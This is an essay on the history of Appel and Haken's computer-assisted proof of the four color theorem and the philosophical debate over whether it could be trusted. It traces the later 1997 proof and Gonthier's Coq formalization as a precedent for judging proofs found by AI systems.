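# The four color theorem's computer proof as a precedent for trusting AI mathematics

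## How the 1976 proof worked and how it came to be accepted

The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while coloring a map of the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer calculation. It was the first major theorem to get a computer-assisted proof, meaning a proof written by people in which a program carries out steps too numerous to do by hand. Mathematicians argued for years about whether to accept it, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could read through and check the whole proof.

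People now cite the case when they ask whether to trust proofs that AI systems find. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) compares it with an OpenAI team's recent proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Cook points out that the 1976 mainframe ran the program it was given and did not generate the proof. The OpenAI team's computers did higher-level work, but Cook does not see the two cases as entirely different.

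How good the comparison with AI mathematics is depends on which of three jobs the computer did in the proof. A computer can calculate cases when people have worked out the argument but the list of cases is too long for them. It can check the steps of a proof if somebody supplies a formal proof, which is written in a fixed logical language with no step omitted. The software in which people write and check formal proofs is called a proof assistant. A computer can also find the argument itself, which AI systems have recently begun to do.

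Appel and Haken used a computer to calculate cases. In *Problem 2.1*, a running set of notes on the theorem, Toft and Jensen distinguish this from checking a proof's steps with a proof checker, which can handle mathematical proofs in general and isn't tailored to the four color problem. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) contrasts Appel and Haken's use of a computer with a case in which AI displaces some of the mathematician's own creative work.

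### The theorem and Kempe's mistake

The theorem requires each region to be in one piece, and it counts two regions as neighbors only if they share a stretch of border, since any number of regions can meet at a single point like slices of a pie. Mathematicians mostly work with a graph instead of the map. *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (Thomas, 1998) constructs the graph by picking a capital in each region and joining the capitals of neighboring regions. The result is a planar graph, a set of points (vertices) and connecting lines (edges) that lie in the plane without crossing. The theorem then says that the vertices of every planar graph can be colored with four colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color.

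Nearly every attack on the problem starts by supposing that the theorem is false. Some planar graphs would then need five colors, and we can choose one with as few vertices as possible. Every planar graph with fewer vertices than this smallest counterexample can be colored with four colors. Adding edges never makes a graph easier to color, so we can also assume that the graph is a triangulation, meaning that its edges divide the whole plane into triangles. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, guarantees that a triangulation has a vertex with five or fewer neighbors.

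In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, set out to show that a smallest counterexample cannot contain a vertex with five or fewer neighbors. The case of three or fewer neighbors is easy. Without the vertex, the rest of the graph can be colored with four colors, and the neighbors use at most three of them, so a color is free for the vertex when it is put back.

Four neighbors take more work. Suppose they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the missing vertex. If no path of only red and blue vertices connects the red and blue neighbors, one can swap the two colors along every red-blue path from the red neighbor. The coloring is still legal, the red neighbor is now blue, and the missing vertex can be red. If such a path does connect them, it forms a loop through the missing vertex, with the green neighbor on one side and the yellow neighbor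 on the other. No green-yellow path can cross this loop, so one can swap green and yellow starting from the green neighbor without changing the yellow neighbor, then use green for the missing vertex. This argument is correct, and mathematicians still call the two-colored paths Kempe chains.

With five neighbors, one color has to appear twice. Say the order is red, blue, red, green, yellow. In the hard case, Kempe removed both reds with two swaps, changing one to yellow and the other to green. Each swap works on its own, but the two areas where the swaps happen can touch, and a yellow vertex may be next to a green one there. One swap turns the yellow vertex red, the other turns the green vertex red, and now two neighbors have the same color. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, he was reluctant to report it, partly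 because Kempe's approach was so elegant. Heawood used what survived of the argument to prove that five colors always suffice.

Kempe's paper is eight pages long, and anyone with the training could read all of it, yet its error stood for 11 years. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) records that the error in another false proof, published by Peter Guthrie Tait in 1880, also stood for 11 years. *Passages of Proof* says that nobody had spotted Kempe's mistake "despite careful checking". The later objection to Appel and Haken's proof was that people could not read all of it, but people had read Kempe's false proof of the same theorem and missed the error.

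### Unavoidable sets and discharging

The case of a vertex with five neighbors remained. If that vertex cannot be ruled out on its own, it may be possible to rule out larger pieces of the graph around it. A configuration is such a piece, together with the ring of vertices around it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every graph under consideration must contain at least one of them, and a configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. An unavoidable set containing only reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of these configurations, which is impossible.

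Mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable using a bookkeeping method called discharging. The following example proves a result that Paul Wernicke published in 1904. Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016) and the ETSU lecture notes *The Four-Color Theorem* each work through a version of it.

By Euler's formula, a triangulation with V vertices has 3V − 6 edges. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet at it. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees add up to 6V − 12. If each vertex has a charge equal to 6 minus its degree, the total charge is 6V − (6V − 12) = 12 in every triangulation. Vertices of degree 5 have charge 1, vertices of degree 6 have charge 0, and vertices of higher degree have negative charge.

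Suppose that every vertex has degree at least 5, and that no vertex of degree 5 is adjacent to another vertex of degree 5 or to one of degree 6. Let each degree-5 vertex send 1/5 of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbors. The total is still 12. The degree-5 vertices now have zero charge, and the degree-6 vertices stay at zero because they receive nothing. A degree-7 vertex started at −1. Its neighbors form a ring around it, and no two degree-5 vertices in the ring are adjacent, so at most three of the seven have degree 5. The vertex therefore ends with at most −1 + 3/5 = −2/5. Vertices of higher degree end up further below zero. So no vertex has positive charge, yet the total is 12, which is impossible. Therefore, every triangulation with all degrees at least 5 contains two adjacent vertices of degree 5, or a vertex of degree 5 adjacent to one of degree 6.

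Wernicke hoped that these two pairs were reducible, but nobody managed to show it. A proof needed many more and larger configurations, with discharging rules suited to them.

### Reducibility and the growth of cases

The classic example of a reducible configuration is the Birkhoff diamond, four vertices of degree 5 inside a ring of six, which G. D. Birkhoff studied in 1913. If a smallest counterexample contained the diamond, removing it would leave a graph that can be colored with four colors. Apart from renaming the colors, there are only 31 ways this could color the ring. In 16 of them the diamond can be colored immediately, and in the other 15 it can be colored after some Kempe swaps. ETSU goes through two of those 15 by hand. Four colors are therefore enough for the whole graph, so the diamond cannot be in a smallest counterexample.

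Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem from about 1935, called configurations of this kind D-reducible. If no swap works for some ring colorings, one can sometimes replace the configuration with a smaller piece of graph so that those colorings never arise. Heesch called configurations where this works C-reducible.

Configurations with larger rings took much longer to check. Each vertex added to the ring can take any of the three colors not used by the vertex before it, so the number of colorings roughly triples with each addition. Wilson gives 31 colorings for a ring of six, 2,461 for a ring of ten and 199,291 for a ring of fourteen. For a ring of eighteen there are more than 16 million. Computer time grew even faster, by a factor of about four per added vertex. Appel and Haken calculated that if a configuration with a ring of fourteen took 25 minutes on average,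 one with a ring of eighteen would take over 100 hours, and a thousand of those would take a fast computer about eleven years.

In lectures in the late 1940s, Heesch said he believed that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed. Haken, then a student at Kiel, attended one and remembers hearing of some ten thousand cases. In 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher with a mathematics degree, wrote a program for Heesch that tested D-reducibility. On the computer in Hanover, a typical configuration with a ring size of twelve took six hours, and they estimated that the full list might take fifty thousand hours. They later moved to a much faster machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York.

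In 1971, Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the laboratory's computer center, found a single configuration whose D-reducibility would have been enough to prove the whole theorem. Heesch recognized it as one he had already listed as D-reducible. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and a 26-hour computer run showed that the configuration was not D-reducible and that Heesch's list was wrong.

### What people did and what the machine did

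By then Heesch had a discharging scheme that left about 8,900 configurations to deal with, some with rings as large as eighteen. Haken thought this was hopeless. While others collected reducible configurations in the hope of assembling an unavoidable set from them, he wanted to build the unavoidable set first, out of configurations that looked likely to be reducible, and test them later. Heesch had found three features that seem to block reducibility and that one can spot without a long calculation. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, remembers Haken explaining that he could look at a small graph and almost always see at once whether it was reducible, although the computer took a long time to determine this.

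Appel, an experienced programmer, joined in 1972. For the first few years, he and Haken used the computer to explore. They ran a discharging procedure, looked at the configurations it produced, then changed the procedure and ran it again, about every two weeks. They later recalled that the program combined the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than what they would have tried themselves. So even in 1976 the machine had a small part in finding the argument. But the proof did not require trusting those strategies, because it depended only on whether the final set of configurations was unavoidable and reducible.

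In late 1975 the discharging procedure ran into problems that required structural changes. Rewriting the program from scratch would have been a huge job, so Appel and Haken did the final version by hand, which also let them make small changes whenever they liked. So the proof that the set of configurations is unavoidable was done by hand, with 487 discharging rules and about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged vertices to go through, while the computer proved that each configuration is reducible. John Koch, a graduate student, devised an efficient test for C-reducibility with rings of eleven, and Appel extended it to rings of twelve, thirteen and fourteen, the largest they needed.

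The programs were written in assembly language, the low-level code of a particular type of machine. Appel and Haken gave each configuration at most 90 minutes on one IBM computer or 30 minutes on a faster one. If it had not proved reducible by then, they replaced it with others, which was usually easy. They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

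Sources give different numbers of configurations, mostly because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. They then found duplicates, as well as configurations that contained smaller ones already on the list, and the version they published in 1977 had 1,482. According to Wilson, they later got down to 1,405. The figure of 1,834, which *Some instructive mathematical errors* and Cook both give, seems to come from between the preprint and the final published list. Thomas credits Appel and Haken with 1,476, as do Bailey and Borwein in *The colorful life of the four-color theorem*, who describe it as a later reduction from 1,936. These differences don't affect whether the theorem is true, since any one complete list would be enough to prove it.

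### From the blackboard to the 1989 book

Appel tested the last configurations in late June 1976 and announced to colleagues on a blackboard that, "modulo careful checking," four colors seemed to be enough. The checking had to be quick because Appel was leaving for France in a month and other groups were close to a proof of their own. Haken's daughter Dorothea had already spent months working through the configurations with the two men. Appel's daughter Laurel now went through 700 pages of detailed working, found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos, and corrected all but fifty herself. Correcting the rest took five days. Haken was impressed by how little damage the mistakes did and took it as a sign that the proof was stable.

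On July 22 they sent complete preprints to everyone in the field. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist of the time, had written two years before that the method was very unlikely to work, but he now publicly supported the proof. A two-page announcement, *Every planar map is four colorable* (1976), followed in September.

Appel and Haken sent the full paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, partly so that they could suggest referees. The referees chosen were nonetheless among the hardest to satisfy. Frank Allaire, who refereed the reducibility part, had better methods for testing reducibility than Appel and Haken and had expected to prove the theorem first. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part, and Appel spent much of a stay in France going through it with Mayer step by step. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* reports that the refereeing included reproducing the reducibility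 results with different programs. This check was important because a bug in low-level code could give the same wrong answer on every machine that ran it, while a separately written program is unlikely to have the same bug.

The paper came out in 1977 in two parts, one on discharging and one on reducibility, with a supplement on microfiche (sheets of miniature photographs of pages). Appel and Haken later wrote that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 microfiche pages with thousands of small verifications. They added that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail."

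Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, checked about 40 percent of the discharging part in the year he had for his master's thesis. Morris Hirsch, citing Appel and Haken in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), reports that Schmidt's check led to 15 corrections in 1981, and that S. Saeki found another error in 1984, which required a small change to one diagram and its checklist. One of the mistakes Schmidt found took Haken two weeks to repair. By then there were rumors that the whole proof had collapsed, and in 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to respond. They replied cheerfully that "it is a pity to spike a good rumor." They explained that people had misread Schmidt's results, described the error, and argued that mistakes of this type do not threaten the proof. Their 1989 book, which Celebratio Mathematica lists at 741 pages, corrected all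 the errors known by then and printed the microfiche pages on paper.

Almost all of the known errors were in the human part of the proof. Schmidt's were in the discharging argument and Saeki's was in a diagram. The errors found between the first computer runs and publication were similar. *Kenneth and Laurel Appel in memoriam* (2013) says that many came from copying the computer output into readable form, and that some lay in the connection between the discharging stage and the input to Koch's program. These last were the closest to computer errors, but they concerned the program's input. No one seems to have found a configuration that the program wrongly passed. Yet Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that people at the time were rightly concerned about bugs in the code, while nobody seemed bothered about possible errors in the ten thousand neighborhoods investigated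 by hand.

Appel and Haken replied that the proof could tolerate mistakes. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, there were plenty of others to replace it, and in 1986 they said that every error found since publication had been repaired within two weeks. This is a good reason to believe the theorem and that their method works, but a weaker reason to believe that the printed argument has no gaps left, since an error has to be found before anyone can repair it, and Schmidt had stopped checking at 40 percent. In the 1990s Thomas and three colleagues tried to check the proof, gave up after a week and wrote a new one. Thomas wrote in 1998 that even the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand had not, as far as he knew, been independently verified in full.

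## What critics, philosophers and historians made of the proof

Some mathematicians wondered whether Appel and Haken's proof was correct. Thomas Tymoczko found it convincing, but asked in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) what kind of knowledge it gives. On the traditional view, people know theorems a priori, by reasoning alone, and know the results of science a posteriori, through observation and experiment. *Revisiting "The New 4CT Problem"* (2024) points out that earlier opponents of this view, such as Mill and Quine, mostly argued from general philosophical positions. Tymoczko argued from an actual proof, and concluded that the four color theorem was the first theorem mathematicians knew a posteriori.

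### Tymoczko's argument

His argument relies on the idea that a proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read through it and check it in full. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable (someone could in principle rewrite them as formal proofs).
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and presumably formalizable, but nobody can survey the part that shows the configurations to be reducible.
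3. Mathematicians accept that part because they trust a computer run, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical.
4. So accepting the theorem means letting something like an experiment into mathematics, which changes what "proof" means.

According to Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, Tymoczko argued that formalizability does not rescue the traditional view, even though a formal proof needs no experiments, because mathematicians believe a formal proof of the theorem exists only if they already believe Appel and Haken's result. That result depends on the computer, so they have to trust the engineers and physicists who designed the machine and the people who wrote the program.

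Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems that others can check, but he justifies some steps by saying that the proof is too long to give and that he has verified it. His colleagues can't always reconstruct these steps, but Simon is so good that they begin to write "Simon says" in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. If we accept the computer but not Simon, we must have better evidence that computers are reliable, and that evidence doesn't come from a surveyable proof.

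Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer reporting a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with a derivation too long and complex for anyone to follow. The example raises the question of whether mathematicians would then give up arithmetic, and Tymoczko used it to suggest that our faith in computers has limits. Womack replies that mathematicians would be just as skeptical of a handwritten proof of the same result, so the example shows how strongly people believe in arithmetic and little about computers.

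Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction between global surveyability, which means grasping why the steps are enough to prove the theorem, and local surveyability, which means being able to check each step. A reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, and can study the rules that the program follows, but can't repeat all of its calculations. The proof is therefore unsurveyable only in the local sense.

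### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

Paul Teller (1980) rejected the premise that a proof must be surveyable to count as a proof. He argued that we want proofs to be surveyable because it is hard to be sure they are correct otherwise. If a reader can't follow a good mathematician's complicated proof, it is still a proof in the same sense of the word. Mathematicians have always extended their means of checking, with pencil and paper, log tables and calculators, and Teller thought the computer was another such extension.

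Womack adds that Tymoczko's premise makes the status of an argument depend on human biology, since one that takes just under a working lifetime to check would be a proof and a slightly longer one would not. She also describes an example by Margarita Levin, in which the population of China does the calculations for a proof by hand, and no single person could survey the result. If Tymoczko accepts this as a traditional proof, it is unclear why he should treat the computer differently. If he doesn't, his argument is not really about computers, and it also casts doubt on a lot of ordinary mathematics.

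Mathematics already had something close to Levin's example. More than a hundred mathematicians wrote 300 to 500 articles to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, before they declared the proof complete in 1981. One of them, Daniel Gorenstein, admitted that it seemed beyond human capacity to write a closely reasoned argument of several hundred pages with absolute accuracy.

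Stuart Shanker (1987) kept the premise that Teller rejected and drew a more drastic conclusion from it than Tymoczko had. Following Wittgenstein, he held that proofs and experiments are different in kind, so a proof cannot be partly an experiment. Since nobody can survey Appel and Haken's argument, he concluded that they had solved the four color problem empirically and had not proved a theorem. Secco and Pereira object that a description of the program also works as a rule for carrying out the calculation. A person following that rule by hand would be calculating, not experimenting, even though nobody would live long enough to finish.

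I find Teller's reply convincing about the meaning of "proof," but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the unread part is correct. To answer that, we have to examine the premise about trusting computers.

### Whether trusting a computer makes the theorem empirical

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) agreed with Tymoczko that the proof rests on empirical evidence, but they denied that this was new. They used one of Tymoczko's examples of a proof that gives a priori knowledge, Gauss's method of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. The numbers 1 to 50 go in one row, with 100 down to 51 underneath. Each of the fifty columns adds to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050.

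To believe this result, one has to be sure that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, and that whoever does the calculation follows them and reports the answer they got. At least some of these are facts about what a person did on paper. Detlefsen and Luker concluded that most mathematical proofs involve empirical considerations.

Hand calculation can go wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Womack retells a case in which two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew its result to reconsider it.

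Still, a person who accepts Detlefsen and Luker's reply has conceded most of what Tymoczko wanted, because the reply makes the four color theorem less special by treating Gauss's sum as empirical too. I think Dag Prawitz's (2008) position is more useful here. He agreed that a theorem established only with the help of a large computation is known a posteriori, but he did not think this makes it less trustworthy. A computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Tymoczko also argued, separately from his claim about a posteriori knowledge, that mathematics can no longer claim to be more certain than any science.

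The kind of computation also matters. Paulson denies that the four color proof made mathematics empirical, and compares it with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When he wrote in 2023, nobody accepted the huge amount of numerical evidence for the hypothesis as a proof. Mathematicians have good reason to be strict. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (Ochigame, 2023) gives the example of a standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to a given number. The earliest known place where the number of primes exceeds the estimate is around 10^316, far beyond the reach of checking numbers one by one.

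Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers is somewhere in between. If a number is not prime, trying any of at least half of the smaller numbers in the test will show this. The chance that such a number passes k random tries is at most 1/2^k, which for fifty tries is less than one in a quadrillion. Detlefsen and Luker were willing to accept this as a method of proof, while Womack thinks that doing so really would bring experiment into mathematics. Appel and Haken's program instead checked every configuration on the list, so if it ran correctly, none of them is an exception.

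Edward Swart, whom Appel and Haken cited in their first announcement, disagreed with Tymoczko. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Together, these ideas make a somewhat awkward reply. Tymoczko was asking how people know the theorem, and calling the truth a priori doesn't answer this. By adding a category, Swart also seems to concede that some results come with less assurance than others.

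Tyler Burge's reply (1998) most directly addresses the premise about trust. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain it by comparing the computer with memory. Suppose I am halfway through a proof and remember that I proved a lemma this morning. I don't test my memory first or add a premise about it to the proof. Burge holds that I am entitled to rely on my memory unless I have a reason to doubt it, and that I infer from the reasoning I remember, not from the fact that I remember it.

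He thought the same applies to a computer that carries out reasoning its users understand. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage and could in principle have done it themselves. They therefore inferred the theorem from the mathematical reasoning the machine carried out, without needing a premise that computers are reliable. Learning that the machine had malfunctioned would take away their justification, but they didn't have to prove beforehand that it was working. Duede and Davey describe the program as checking whether graphs can be colored with four colors. It actually tested configurations for reducibility, but the argument works equally well for the real program.

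This also answers the story about Simon. Burge held that when nobody else can understand a genius's reasoning, a good track record gives us inductive evidence for what the genius tells us, but no a priori justification. We have better grounds for trusting a computer running a program that we understand than for trusting Simon.

Michael Resnik observed that probably nobody involved in the four color computation knew all the mathematics, computer science, electronics, chemistry and physics needed to explain why its output was reliable evidence. Burge can reply that the facts such an explanation would cite make the reasoning possible but aren't part of its justification, just as I can rely on my memory without knowing neuroscience. I think the disagreement between Burge and Tymoczko depends mainly on whether one accepts this distinction.

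Burge's argument also works best for Appel and Haken themselves. Most mathematicians never studied the program and believe the theorem because other people told them the proof is correct. Wong also uses Burge's ideas to defend the possibility of a priori knowledge through testimony. This kind of trust can be personal. Lipton had no first-hand knowledge of the proof but was inclined to believe it was correct. He knew Appel's son, and he liked Haken's habit of giving earlier mathematicians four-fifths of the credit, remarking that "someone like that deserves to be right."

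Duede and Davey then consider a computer running an AI system. If a neural network had classified graphs correctly in every test, we would have strong inductive evidence for its next answer, but Burge's argument would not apply because we could not say how the network reached that answer. The case is different if the system writes out a complete proof in a suitable form and an ordinary program checks each step, because we understand what the checking program does, even if the proof is too long for us and we don't know how the AI found it. They conclude that we can get a priori knowledge this way from the checker, but not from the AI.

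### Doubt about correctness and the wish to understand

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. He thought it reflected people's desire also to understand the proof. He compared it to the experience of people first using computers for large calculations, who may print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they wanted understanding rather than a list.

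Some early critics objected that the proof lacked structure and elegance, and Ian Stewart complained that it did not explain the theorem. Womack defends it as a proof in the traditional sense but also finds it unsatisfying, because it doesn't identify what about planar graphs makes four colors enough.

But people did doubt that the proof was correct, especially in the first years. When Haken's son, then a graduate student at Berkeley, gave a talk about it there in 1977, the audience's doubts were about whether the proof was correct, and they weren't asking for a better explanation. Secco and Pereira report Appel's recollection that listeners over forty could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not be convinced that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

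Computer scientists complained that nobody had formally verified the programs. Appel answered in 1984 that most mathematicians with some computing background would be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to check the inputs and some output showing that it had finished. Anyone still worried could write and run their own program. His answer addresses worries about mistakes, but it doesn't help people who want to know why the theorem holds. The 1980s rumors that the proof had failed were also about correctness.

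Others may have had a third objection, that mathematicians should do the work themselves. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, recalled at a meeting reported by Plus magazine that some mathematicians thought using a computer was cheating. This could also mean that they distrusted the result or wanted an explanation that the proof didn't give.

Thurston seems right to me about the dissatisfaction that lasted, but not about the whole controversy. By 1994 the theorem had survived almost two decades of scrutiny, which made it easier to forget that people had once seriously worried about it.

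Swart objected that the complaint about explanation would apply equally to every other proof by exhaustion. All such proofs reduce the theorem to a set of cases, show that the list is complete and then check each case. The list may be short enough to go through in one's head or so long that it takes a computer. This is true, but length can still affect understanding, since a reader who may notice what four cases have in common probably won't do so with 1,482.

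A feeling of understanding is also not evidence that a proof is correct. Kempe's false proof seemed to show why four colors are enough.

### Two standards of proof

Ochigame connects disputes of this kind with two ideals of proof, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named after Descartes and Leibniz. A Cartesian proof is one that a person can, after studying it, understand completely and hold in mind all at once. A Leibnizian proof lays out every step so that someone can check it mechanically, line by line.

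Hardly any real mathematics meets either ideal, so mathematicians use weaker versions. For a long proof, they need only understand the general strategy and follow the parts one at a time. For a very specialized proof, some group of trusted specialists must understand each part. The weaker Leibnizian standard requires only that every step could in principle be derived from axioms, although almost nobody writes the derivation down. Ochigame suggests that the Leibnizian standard settles what counts as valid in principle, while in practice mathematicians decide by trying to understand the proof, through peer review and seminars.

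Appel and Haken's proof was too long for anyone to grasp as a whole, and it was not a formal proof. According to Ochigame, accepting it required a new practical standard of understanding the general strategy and the program that checked the cases. This standard moved further away from the Cartesian ideal, which would explain why so many people were uneasy about the proof.

A proof written for a proof assistant comes much closer to the Leibnizian ideal, but people still need understanding to check that the theorem in the computer is the one they meant. When Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot put Peter Scholze's definition of perfectoid spaces into the proof assistant Lean in 2020, they first had to write thousands of lines of code for other definitions and theorems. They then worked hard to establish that the code described the objects Scholze had in mind.

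Ochigame also considered a standard under which mathematicians would accept a proof they don't understand at all because they trust the programs that found and checked it. In the four color case they at least understood the strategy, and people who write a proof for a proof assistant understand that proof. In 2023 Ochigame knew of no important theorem first proved by a deeply automated search with little human guidance, and predicted intense debate if such a proof appeared and nobody could understand it. AI systems have since found proofs of major theorems, so whether to accept such a proof is no longer a hypothetical question, though people may be able to follow a proof that an AI found.

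### What automation leaves for people to decide

The historian Stephanie Dick's article *AfterMath* (2011), in the history of science journal *Isis*, is about the Automated Reasoning Assistant, or AURA, a theorem prover that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago developed in the 1970s and 1980s. People using AURA made new contributions to pure mathematics. Dick describes how the researchers worked back and forth with the program and how this changed their own mathematical intuition. Ochigame cites her account as evidence that people in the field already recognized that "automated" theorem proving needs human insight at certain points.

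Her 2015 Harvard dissertation sets AURA beside two programs from the 1950s whose builders disagreed about what they were automating. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, which could prove theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. They regarded human minds and computers as "species of the same genus." Hao Wang, who wrote the other program, emphasized the differences between people and machines, an emphasis Dick has traced to a theory of human reason inspired by Marxist philosophy.

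Dick's Keyfitz Lecture of May 2026 was about the QED Project, a proposal from the 1990s to put all important mathematics into a computer system that would check every proof. She claims that automating proof builds in decisions about trust, authority and labor. In a project like QED, for example, users would have to trust the checking program, somebody would have to choose the axioms and official definitions, and a great many people would have to write out steps that published papers leave to the reader.

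These choices affect mathematicians because a system's axioms limit what they can state and prove in it, and some kinds of mathematics are easier to express in one system than in another. Ochigame notes that much of what specialists know is unpublished, so formalizing a subject takes a lot more than translating its papers. Yet there is no consistent way to reward people who produce a computer-checked proof of a known theorem, since credit usually goes to whoever first published a proof.

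Dick's main cases are theorem provers, which Appel and Haken did not use, but their project also raises questions about labor and credit. John Koch, who worked on the reducibility programs, was a co-author of the second part of the 1977 paper, but Dorothea Haken and Laurel Appel, who did much of the checking by hand, were not authors of either part.

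## How later proofs and proof assistants answered the doubts

### A new proof instead of a check

The graph theorists Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up on checking Appel and Haken's proof in 1993. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), they wrote that the use of a computer might be "a necessary evil" and that the unchecked hand work was more disturbing.

Checking the old proof would have meant writing a lot of software and typing in descriptions of about 1,400 graphs, and this would have covered only reducibility, the less controversial part. They decided it would be easier, and more fun, to work out their own proof, which took them a year.

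The new proof follows the same plan as the old one, with an unavoidable set of 633 reducible configurations. It uses 32 discharging rules, compared with Appel and Haken's 487, and some of the 32 come from a method of Jean Mayer, Appel and Haken's referee. After the new rules move the charge, at least one vertex still has positive charge, and one of the 633 configurations always lies within two steps of it. Heesch had conjectured that such a proof was possible. Appel and Haken sometimes had to look further away, where a configuration can wrap around and run into itself, and this caused many of the complications in their proof.

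If the positively charged vertex has at most six neighbors, or at least twelve, a fairly short argument proves that the configuration is present. The cases with seven to eleven neighbors are much harder. The team wrote them out in a formal language that a computer can check in a few minutes. A person could check them in a few months, but each of the roughly 13,000 lines takes some thought, and Thomas admitted that he and his coauthors did not have the persistence to do it.

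Mathematicians later dealt with the doubts about the hand-checked part of the 1976 proof by giving that part to a computer too. This was reasonable, since almost all the known errors in the proof were in work done by hand.

The team also put its programs and data online. Thomas's student Tom Fowler verified the reducibility part, and another of his students, Christopher Carl Heckman, wrote a separate version of the unavoidability part in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the graph theorist Bojan Mohar, confirmed both parts with independent programs.

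According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians accepted the 1997 proof immediately. Readers still had to trust the machine and the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. Thomas argued that a computer error is very unlikely to appear in exactly the same way with every compiler and operating system, and that a person checking as many cases is far more likely to make a mistake. But he conceded that a program is much harder to check than a written proof of the same length.

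The proof also gives a method for coloring a graph. The method finds a reducible configuration, replaces it with something smaller, colors the smaller graph the same way, and extends the coloring to the original graph with Kempe swaps. Each round takes time proportional to the number of vertices, n, and removes only a few vertices, so there are about n rounds and the total time is proportional to n². Appel and Haken's method took time proportional to n⁴. If the graph doubles in size, the newer method takes about four times as long and theirs about sixteen times.

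### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, still had doubts. In *Formal Proof* (2008), he pointed out that running a program several times on the same input is weak evidence that its answer is right, because the most common "computer" error is a programmer's mistake, which the program will repeat on every run. Even separately written programs, like those of Fijavž, can share a mistake if the programmers misunderstand the same paper in the same way.

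Gonthier's solution was to write a program together with a formal proof that the program is correct. He used Coq (now Rocq), a proof assistant whose logical language includes a small programming language. For reducibility, the method has four steps:

1. Write a program that takes a description of a configuration, does the Kempe-swap calculations and returns "true" or "false".
2. Define separately, in mathematical terms, what it means for a configuration to be reducible.
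3. Prove once, for all configurations, that if the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible.
4. Run the program on each of the 633 configurations from the 1997 proof.

Step 3 rules out any bug that makes the program return "true" for a configuration that isn't reducible, because the claim in step 3 would then be false and Coq would not accept a proof of it. The program could still return "false" for a reducible configuration, but this would only have stopped Gonthier from finishing the proof.

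Step 4 works because calculation is part of Coq's logic. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, Coq computes 2 + 2 and compares the two sides. In the same way, it can prove that the program returns "true" for a particular configuration by running the program. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2005) gives an example from the 137 configurations with a ring of fourteen, the largest size in the proof. Written out in full, the argument for this one configuration would go through about 20 million cases. In Coq it takes two logical steps and an hour of computing.

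In 2000, Gonthier set out to verify only part of the 1997 code, to find out how far proof assistants had come. He succeeded, but was then unsure whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. If his definition of "reducible" was subtly wrong, he had proved the wrong thing about the program. He saw only one way to settle this, which was to formalize the entire proof, because a faulty definition would then cause trouble where the rest of the proof relied on it. He finished in 2005.

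The reducibility program took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory took a few years. Mathematicians often justify "obvious" facts about planar maps by pointing to a picture, but a Coq proof can't rely on pictures. Gonthier instead described maps using three permutations of a finite set of points. He defined a planar map as one that satisfies a version of Euler's formula, which a computer can check by counting.

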